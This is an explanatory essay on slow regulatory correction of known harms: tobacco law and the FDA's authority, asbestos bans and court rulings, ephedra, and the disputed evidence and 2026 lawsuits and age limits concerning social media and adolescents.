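A later law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, but it also had advantages for the industry. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per person had fallen while both were on the air. The ban removed the advertisements and most of the free anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again for a few years. The law also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

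### Too dangerous to regulate

Tobacco also had a mandate gap, and Congress deliberately created much of it. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 all excluded tobacco. In 1975 a federal court ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could act against high-tar cigarettes under an older law on hazardous substances. The next year Congress amended that law to exclude tobacco too.

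That left the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had always said it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it changed its mind, reasoning that nicotine was a drug, because it affects the body and manufacturers intended that effect, and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. Since 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before they were 18, the FDA aimed its rules at children. It banned sales to under-18s, required photo identification from buyers under 27, and prohibited outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds.

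The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion started from the rule that any drug or device on the market must be safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA had itself documented that cigarettes were unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If the law covered cigarettes, O'Connor argued, the agency would have to ban them, and Congress plainly did not want a ban. She concluded that the law did not cover cigarettes, so the FDA's evidence of harm had weakened its own claim to regulate them.

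O'Connor's other main argument was historical. Since 1965, Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health while the FDA said it had no authority to regulate tobacco. Congress had also rejected several bills that would have granted that authority. She took this as evidence that Congress had accepted the FDA's view and wanted no agency to have a significant role in making tobacco policy. She also doubted that Congress would have given an agency a decision of such economic and political importance in such an obscure way.

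Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nicotine fitted the law's definition of a drug and that the law existed to protect public health. He said the FDA would not have to ban cigarettes and could choose a milder remedy if a ban would do more harm, for instance by driving addicted smokers to a black market. He thought the later laws left the question of the FDA's authority open. He also argued that the agency had good reason to change its position, because by the 1990s it had much better evidence that the companies intended nicotine's effects.

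Breyer's reading seems more natural if one looks only at the definition of a drug, but O'Connor had a fair point that the FDA was stretching a law meant for medicines. Whoever was right, the case shows how delay can make a harm harder to correct, because thirty-five years of weak legislation had become a legal argument against stronger regulation.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. The Act, passed 59 years after the first strong studies, solved O'Connor's puzzle. It replaced the test of safety and effectiveness with a test of whether a rule is appropriate for protecting public health. The FDA may order less nicotine in cigarettes but may not ban them or require zero nicotine.

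### What reduced smoking

Smoking fell well before the FDA had any authority over tobacco. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) credits taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and a change in what people considered acceptable. Price matters because even addicted smokers respond to it somewhat, and teenagers have little money. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically cuts consumption by about 4%.

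Smoke-free laws gained support once researchers had shown that other people's smoke was harmful. This gave non-smokers, who had little to gain from warning labels, their own reason to want such laws.

Lawsuits by smokers had mostly failed, because juries tended to think that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could hardly argue that the state had chosen that risk. Other states followed, and in November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising and to close the research body that had grown out of the 1954 committee, and they raised prices to cover the cost.

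But the settlement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking. It also tied the payments to the number of cigarettes sold, which gave states a financial interest in continued sales.

Smoking declined unevenly in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Current cigarette smoking among adults aged 18 and over* shows that 42.4% of American adults smoked in 1965, 25.5% in 1990, 20.6% in 2009 and 14.0% in 2019. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 9.1%. Changes to the survey make the comparisons approximate, but the pattern is clear enough. Smoking fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year until 1990, by less than 0.3 points a year from then until 2009, and by about 0.7 points a year after that.

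The slow middle period is hard to explain by the passage of time, or by the 1998 settlement alone. It was slow partly because young people kept taking up smoking. Among men aged 18 to 24, 26.6% smoked in 1990, 28.0% in 2009 and 7.8% in 2019. The recent fall followed a large federal tax rise in 2009 and the new FDA powers, but electronic cigarettes were also spreading at the time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

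### Slow correction, or correction delayed?

This can be read as a success. A free country reduced a very popular, addictive habit by nearly four fifths without banning it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says the decline has saved millions of lives. Time helped in some ways, as the studies of doctors matured, company documents became public, and people who had never started smoking replaced generations of smokers.

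The correction is real, but it isn't good evidence that more time was needed. Governments could have taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted advertising or printed a frank warning in the 1950s, with no new inventions and little more science. Much of the delay after 1950 came from what companies and legislators did. The harm also continues. US Tobacco Atlas' *Tobacco Use* counts 25 million American adults who still smoke, and many former smokers will fall ill from cigarettes they smoked decades ago.

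This progress could also be reversed. In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to sustain addiction, but in the same month the new administration withdrew a planned ban on menthol cigarettes. It later eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health. Adult smoking fell below 10% for the first time in 2024, but outside researchers had to report this from the government's survey data.

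Britain has gone further. The Tobacco and Vapes Act received Royal Assent in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become (NHS, 2024, *What is the new law on tobacco*, updated November 2026). The oldest people affected turn 18 that day, so nobody who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose that right. This is a clever way around lock-in because existing smokers don't have to change anything, but governments must keep the law in place for decades. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022 and repealed it in 2024, before the sales ban had taken effect.

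## Asbestos and other known harms that no authority could stop

Congress excluded tobacco from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 but not asbestos, so the EPA had explicit power to ban a mineral that doctors knew to be deadly. It issued a ban in 1989, but a court struck down most of it two years later. The EPA did not issue another until 2024, 126 years after a British factory inspector first warned about asbestos dust.

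### The factory inspectors

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and can be spun into cloth. Mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making over 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. In *Asbestos*, another chapter from the European "Late lessons" project, Gee and Greenberg write that officials ignored her report and two similar ones that followed, though nobody had refuted them.

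In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with badly damaged lungs. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people working in his room when he started there. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories reportedly now took considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

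The first proper health study appeared in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. No one employed for less than four years had it. Among those employed for at least 20 years, the share was 66% according to Gee and Greenberg, and 80% according to *It took 80 years to act* (Lean, 1996). The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out workers who had already quit because of illness.

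Britain now had firm evidence, an inspectorate and, from 1931, the world's first rules on asbestos dust. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and people who installed asbestos insulation often faced greater danger than those who made it. The inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Lean quotes a letter in which one asbestos manufacturer proposed to another "stretching the regulations for our own ends".

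### A disease that takes forty years

Asbestos also causes cancer. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that workers with at least 20 years' exposure at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some as children playing on mine waste.

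A few months of exposure to asbestos seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, which appeared about 40 years later on average and usually killed within a year. In the late 1990s, researchers expected about 250,000 cases in the European Union over the following 35 years. Including lung cancer and asbestosis, they expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths. New laws could not prevent most of these deaths because the people had already inhaled the fibres.

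Latency also gave the industry an argument that was hard to refute. At any time, the evidence of disease came from conditions 20 to 40 years earlier. Factories had usually become less dusty since then, so manufacturers could say that present conditions were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years, by which time the factories were cleaner still and manufacturers could make the same argument again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had reasoned this way in 1906, and a study presented in 1964 suggested that the hazards at the Rochdale factory might have been completely eliminated.

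Healthy old workers also made asbestos seem safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party, a group that excluded everyone who had already died of asbestos disease.

More time produced better evidence, and substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 people. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims in total between 1969 and 2030.

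### The American ban of 1989

The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to regulate a chemical if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk". The agency could choose from measures that included warning labels and a total ban, but it had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements".

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. It reviewed over a hundred studies, held public meetings and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1997. The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to later benefits, and would cost $450–800 million. The estimates of lives saved are low partly because the EPA counted benefits over only thirteen years and because a ban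 on future products could not help people already exposed.

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the rule. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the EPA could use the Act against a problem that spanned many industries, but he objected to how the agency had justified a ban.

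Smith read the words "least burdensome" as requiring the EPA to start with the mildest measure and work up. It had to calculate the costs and benefits of each option and show that the option would leave too much risk before moving to a stricter one, so it could impose a ban only after rejecting every milder option. The EPA had compared only two situations, a ban and no further rules under the Act. It had not estimated how many lives milder rules would save, because it believed that no exposure was safe. Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

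The agency also had to justify the ban separately for each product. If a product had no substitute, the EPA needed a stronger case. If challengers offered credible evidence that the likely substitutes were dangerous too, the EPA had to compare the dangers. The costs had to be reasonable in relation to the benefits, and benefits the agency had not quantified could affect the outcome only in close cases. The EPA had to support all this with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts usually apply to an agency's rules.

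The court sent the rule back, so the EPA could have done the missing analysis and tried again. But the agency had already spent ten years on the first attempt, and it gave up. Only the bans on new uses and on a few products that had already left the market survived. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter after this defeat.

### The case for a heavy burden of proof

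Smith had some good arguments. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent. But according to a study the EPA had commissioned, safe substitutes for replacement brakes might not be available soon. Older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and if other materials stopped them less well, the ban might have killed more people on the roads than it saved from cancer. The EPA had not studied this. It had also declined to assess the risks of PVC pipe, a likely substitute for asbestos pipe, while conceding that making PVC might cause as much cancer.

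Cost was another problem. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives for $128–227 million, or $43–76 million each. It expected its ban on asbestos shingles to save a third of a life for $23–34 million. Spending that much on one danger can lead to more deaths overall if the same money would save more people elsewhere. Nakayama (1992) cites a judge who had earlier objected to spending $7.6 million and 150 staff years to prevent one cancer death every 13 years.

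But these were the most expensive parts of the ban. By the EPA's totals, the whole ban would have cost roughly $2–5 million per life saved. Smith was right that a sensible ban on brakes does not justify a wasteful ban on pipe. But he could have upheld the rule for brakes on new cars, since nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes. He wrote that this part of the ban seemed reasonable, but he struck it down because the EPA had not first considered and rejected milder measures.

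The court also wanted the EPA to discount the value of each life saved from the date of illness rather than the date of exposure. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death prevented 40 years from now counts less than a third as much as one prevented today. Economists often discount future benefits, but the effect here is perverse, because the longer a product takes to kill people, the weaker the case for banning it.

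A strict burden of proof makes needless bans less likely, but it also makes harmful products more likely to stay on sale. Whether it is worth having depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. In 1967 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, called it "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances, arguing that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. For asbestos, at least, waiting did more harm than banning it too early would have done.

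### The law after 2016

Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in 2016. It also told the EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable without considering costs, and to restrict any chemical that posed such a risk. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, including replacement brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Companies had from a few months to several years to comply. The rule does not cover the asbestos already in buildings.

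Chemical companies challenged the rule for going too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. The EPA considered revising the rule but dropped the idea in July 2025. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, held that none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury that American law requires of anyone who sues. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the union described thousands of exposed workers without naming any of them.

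So the ban stands, but the court never examined the evidence for it. Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, another panel of the same court had examined the evidence for a similar rule and struck the rule down. That rule banned 40 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court required the EPA to show an unreasonable risk for each use rather than for the chemical as a whole. The court also found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment, according to the same article. *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* (Hitchcock, 2026) says the agency had worked on the chemical for 12 years. Even without the "least burdensome" test, the EPA has to prove a great deal before it can act.

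Some other laws impose a lighter burden. In August 2026 a different appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under the law on cleaning up polluted sites. That law applies to substances that "may" present a substantial danger, and the court ruled that the EPA did not have to be certain. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, traces this principle to the leaded petrol case, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*.

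### Ephedra

Dietary supplements show the same problem on a shorter timescale. Ephedra is a herb containing ephedrine, a stimulant that raises heart rate and blood pressure. In the 1990s many Americans took it to lose weight or improve athletic performance. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let companies sell supplements without first showing that they were safe. The FDA could ban a supplement only by proving that it presented "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

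In 1997 the FDA proposed limits on the dose. Congress's auditors judged the evidence for those particular limits too weak, and the agency withdrew them in 2000. Better evidence was hard to get because companies did not have to pass customers' complaints on to the agency. Metabolife, a leading seller, had records of more than 14,000 calls about health problems, but the FDA did not see them until 2002.

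In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old professional baseball player, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. A year later the FDA issued a ban that took effect in April 2004. By then the agency had reports of about 155 deaths, though the reports could not establish that ephedra had caused each one. It argued that because ephedra produced only modest, short-term weight loss, even a small risk of a heart attack or stroke was unreasonable. A federal judge rejected this reasoning for low doses in 2005, but an appeals court restored the full ban in 2006.

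### Six kinds of mandate gap

These cases, together with leaded petrol and tobacco, suggest that mandate gaps come in six kinds.

1. No law covers the product. The US Surgeon General was in this position with leaded petrol in 1925.
2. A law excludes the product. Congress did this repeatedly for tobacco.
3. The power exists, but the proof demanded is too high. After 1991 the EPA could ban an asbestos product only by first analysing and rejecting every milder measure.
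4. Authority is divided. Separate American agencies dealt with asbestos in factories, mines and consumer goods, and the EPA argued that none of them could control it from production to disposal.
5. The agency lacks information or staff. The FDA had to prove that ephedra was dangerous while a company kept thousands of complaints to itself.
6. The harm crosses borders. As rich countries restricted asbestos, most of its use shifted to developing countries, where American and European regulators had no power to protect workers. Canada, which mined it, even challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, and lost.

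One product can fall into several of these gaps. With ephedra, the FDA faced a heavy burden of proof and lacked the information it needed to meet it.

Legislators can close most of these gaps, but in the United States they have been slow to do so. After the asbestos ruling, Congress took 25 years to remove the "least burdensome" test. It did not require supplement makers to report serious harms until December 2006, more than two years after the ephedra ban took effect.

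## Social media and adolescents: two decades and still disputed

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, whereas doctors knew that asbestos killed people long before any authority banned it. Facebook opened at Harvard University in February 2004, and the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). The mental health of American teenagers got worse over much of that period. Researchers were still disputing whether social media caused the decline when Australia set a minimum age for its use in December 2025 and American juries began hearing cases in 2026.

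### Haidt and his critics

The best-known case against social media is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt argues that childhood changed between about 2010 and 2015, as smartphones replaced unsupervised play and time with friends. Depression and self-harm among American girls began to rise steeply around 2012, soon after the launch of Instagram, and he finds similar trends in several other rich countries. He thinks girls suffer most because social media invites constant comparison with others.

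Haidt also argues that social media harms whole groups. A girl who quits Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel worse, because she misses whatever they arrange there. Researchers who pay individuals to give up social media could therefore find little benefit even if a whole school would be happier without it. This is why he wants common rules, including a minimum age of 16.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, herself among them, had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found small effects or none. Most of the evidence was correlational, and studies that followed teenagers over time often suggested that those already struggling used social media more, or differently. She worried that blaming phones would distract from causes such as poverty and violence.

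Other critics think part of the American rise appears only because doctors began screening teenage girls for depression more often after 2011 and hospitals changed how they recorded self-harm. Haidt answers that anonymous surveys of teenagers show the rise too, and changes in medical record-keeping cannot easily explain that.

### What the studies found

Odgers' side relies heavily on work by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who used three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways and may settle on one that gives a striking result, so Orben and Przybylski ran the whole range of analyses and looked at the overall pattern. In *Improving Transparency*, the version of the study in her doctoral thesis, Orben reports that more use of digital technology went with slightly lower well-being but explained at most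 0.4% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being. Orben judged the link with technology probably too small to justify a change in policy.

Haidt and his colleagues objected that this figure combines social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations closer to 0.2. That is a fair criticism of the potato comparison, but a correlation of either size could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

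A better test needs some people to get social media for reasons unrelated to their mood. Facebook provided such a test when it opened to American colleges in stages between February 2004 and September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with seventeen waves of a national student health survey. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same months at colleges still without it. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between colleges and of any trend that affected all students alike. It assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups of colleges.

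Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The researchers equate this to about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect was stronger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus, and if anything it grew with longer exposure. Under assumptions the researchers call relatively strong, Facebook would account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

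Because whole colleges got Facebook at once, this design captures the group effects that matter to Haidt. Its weakness is that it studies an early version of Facebook. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls the method clever but notes that the site then had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues also caution that their results are not direct evidence about later features or about people who were not college students.

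*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which took place before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

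Staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. By comparison, the average psychological treatment has an effect of about 0.27. Among women aged 18 to 24, however, staying off Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111, more than twice the estimate for any other group. That fits Haidt's argument, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

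The experiment by Allcott and colleagues included nobody under 18, and fewer than 1% of the people invited finished it. Participants logged off while their friends stayed online, and they spent most of the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore measured the effect of swapping Instagram for something like TikTok more than the effect of living without social media. It also casts doubt on the correlational studies, because the usual non-experimental methods gave wrong answers, in unpredictable directions, when the researchers applied them to the experiment's data.

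Recent studies of younger adolescents conflict. In 2025 the paediatrician Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on nearly 12,000 American children followed from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be worse a year later, but worse symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression. Reviews of experiments conflict too. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that many of those experiments lasted a week or less, when people who have just quit might be in withdrawal.

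Social media probably harms young people slightly on average, and some young women more. A small average harm can matter when nearly everyone is exposed, as when lead lowered children's IQs by a few points. But nobody has shown that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health, and there is still little good evidence on children under 16.

### Why twenty years did not settle it

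Social media was easiest to study at the beginning. Facebook's staged opening gave researchers a comparison group for about two and a half years, until the site opened to the public. Nobody planned a study around the staged opening, and Braghieri and colleagues published their study of it sixteen years after it ended. By then most young people were using social media, and those who weren't differed from the rest in other ways, such as having stricter parents. Teenagers without accounts also lived among friends who had them.

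The products changed faster than researchers could study them. Facebook added its news feed in 2006, Instagram launched in 2010, and within another decade TikTok had made it normal to scroll through an endless feed of short videos chosen by an algorithm. The results of the 2020 experiment appeared in April 2025. A finding about one version of Instagram may be out of date by the time it is published, whereas a 1950 study of cigarettes still applied fairly well to the cigarettes of 1960.

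The companies also hold the best data. They know what each user watched and for how long, while outside researchers often have to ask teenagers to estimate it. The 2020 experiment went ahead with accurate records because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to cooperate. Under the terms, independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

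Outsiders' access to platform data then shrank. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertisements in 2021. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track what was spreading on its platforms. To study smoking, Doll and Hill had needed only patients and death certificates, which tobacco companies could not withhold.

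The European Union has tried to reverse this through its Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a right to data from large platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making even public data too hard to obtain. In December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for the same reason.

### Meta's own research

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. Staff had written on a slide in 2019 that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook had not published this research. It was also planning a version of Instagram for children under 13, which it soon put on hold.

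The slides showed that employees had asked about harm and received worrying answers, but not that Instagram had caused the harm. The figure of one in three covered only girls who said they had body image problems, and it relied on their own judgement of the cause, with no comparison group. The company replied that for eleven of the twelve problems in one survey, all except body image, more of the girls who struggled thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. That reply also relies on what teenagers believe about causes.

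Stronger material became public in November 2025, when a court unsealed filings in the American lawsuits. According to the plaintiffs, Meta ran a study with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and one employee worried that silence would make the company look like the tobacco firms. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, which may be true, since participants knew what the study was testing. But the finding is consistent with the larger 2020 experiment, and outsiders could have judged the method if Meta had released the study.

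Some harms are much easier to attribute to social media than changes in average mental health. In an internal survey of Instagram users in 2021, about one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on the platform in the previous week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, made this public in 2023. Because these advances happened on the platform itself, linking them to it doesn't require decades of research, and the dispute over average mental health is a poor reason to delay stopping them.

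### Advertising and the law

Users pay nothing for these services, and Meta, which earned $201 billion in 2025 according to India Currents, gets nearly all its revenue from advertising. Users see more advertisements the longer they stay on the app, so features that keep teenagers scrolling are profitable. A company that limits these features may also lose teenagers to a rival, since much of the time saved in the 2020 experiment went to other apps.

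American law put little pressure on the companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Without it, sites might have had to vet every comment or host none. But courts read it broadly, and some extended it to the algorithms that choose which posts people see. For years this stopped most lawsuits before the companies had to hand over any documents.

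The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. An early draft set the age at 16. The law protects children's data but does not regulate how apps affect their sleep or mood. For services aimed at the general public, it applies only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so a company could ask for a date of birth, accept the answer and avoid finding out more.

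The Federal Trade Commission could punish deception and breaches of children's privacy, but no federal agency had clear power over addictive design, which was another mandate gap. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have given social media platforms a duty of care towards minors. The House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

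Australia acted first. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Children and parents face no penalty, but companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s had a small early effect. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). The share using social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the law either kept them or opened new ones. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was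 investigating five platforms. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

A University of Newcastle team tracked 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the law took effect until three months after, and published the results in the *British Medical Journal*. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, and between 15% and 19% of the adolescents admitted to using a fake account. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use among the younger teenagers would otherwise have risen too, the law had a little more effect than the raw figures suggest, but 408 people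 are too few to be sure.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded in June that too many children were still on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to Reuters' *Australia PM* (2026). iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that his government also compared the law to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable, since people do not expect a drinking age to stop every underage drinker. Enforcement has continued, and Meta said on 6 December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it in November as a modest and justified limit on political expression.

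### The American trials of 2026

In the United States the change came through the courts. Lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over design features such as endless scrolling, rather than over what users had posted. They borrowed a claim from the tobacco lawsuits, that the makers of an addictive product had hidden what they knew. By 2026 two groups of cases, one in California's courts and one in the federal courts, each contained more than 3,000 claims.

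The first trial opened in Los Angeles early in the year. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had used their platforms since childhood. The companies were ordered to pay $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

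Few other cases got that far. The first school district due for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled with all four companies it had sued. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that similar claims by schools could in theory cost the industry almost $400 billion (Claims Journal, 2026). In August, a trial in Oakland of claims by four states ended within ten days when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

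The main settlement would also change the products. Teenagers would generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Once the court approves them, these limits would be legally binding, unlike a company policy that Meta could drop. About 30% of the money is due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching limits and pay a matching share (Fortune, 2026). This condition sensibly addresses the fear of losing users to rivals, but it also lets Meta put pressure on them.

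The payments are spread over ten years, so even if Meta pays the full sum, the average annual payment is less than 1% of its yearly revenue (Rossini, 2026, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*). The limits on use may matter more to the company than the payments, because they reduce the user time it can sell to advertisers.

These cases have done little to settle whether social media harms teenagers. A jury decides whether a product harmed one person, so its verdict is little evidence about teenagers in general. Courts chose a few early trials to show how juries would judge the rest, but in November Snap, which owns Snapchat, became the last of four companies to settle with two teenagers whose cases were about to be heard. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who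 thinks the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a particular feature harmed a particular girl. He thinks they are settling cases they might win because they fear a hostile jury. The companies admit no liability in the settlements, which set no precedent and are confidential in many individual cases.

### Corrections or untested remedies?

These measures are still untested as remedies. A correction has to reduce the harm, and the Australian figures so far cover only accounts and use, not whether anyone sleeps better or feels less depressed. There is even less evidence for the American limits, since nobody has published a trial of a two-hour cap and a night-time block on millions of teenagers.

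Weak results from Australia's ban would not settle the scientific dispute. If Odgers is right, even a fully enforced ban would do little for mental health. Haidt's view also implies little benefit from a ban that leaves four in five children on social media, because a child who leaves still has most of her friends online. Researchers could distinguish between the two views only if most children obeyed the ban.

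There is still a case for acting before the evidence is complete, because a parliament can repeal a mistaken age limit far more easily than a country can remove asbestos from its buildings. But while in force, the limit would cut some isolated teenagers off from online friends they rely on, and checking everyone's age would mean collecting more personal data from adults as well as children.

The new laws may give researchers a comparison group again. Australia applied its age limit nationwide on one day, so no Australian children remained under the old rules. But Australia's regulator is running a two-year study, and Britain, France, Spain, Norway and other countries have moved towards similar limits on different timetables. If these countries start at different times and measure children's mental health in the same way beforehand, researchers could compare countries as Braghieri and colleagues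 compared colleges.

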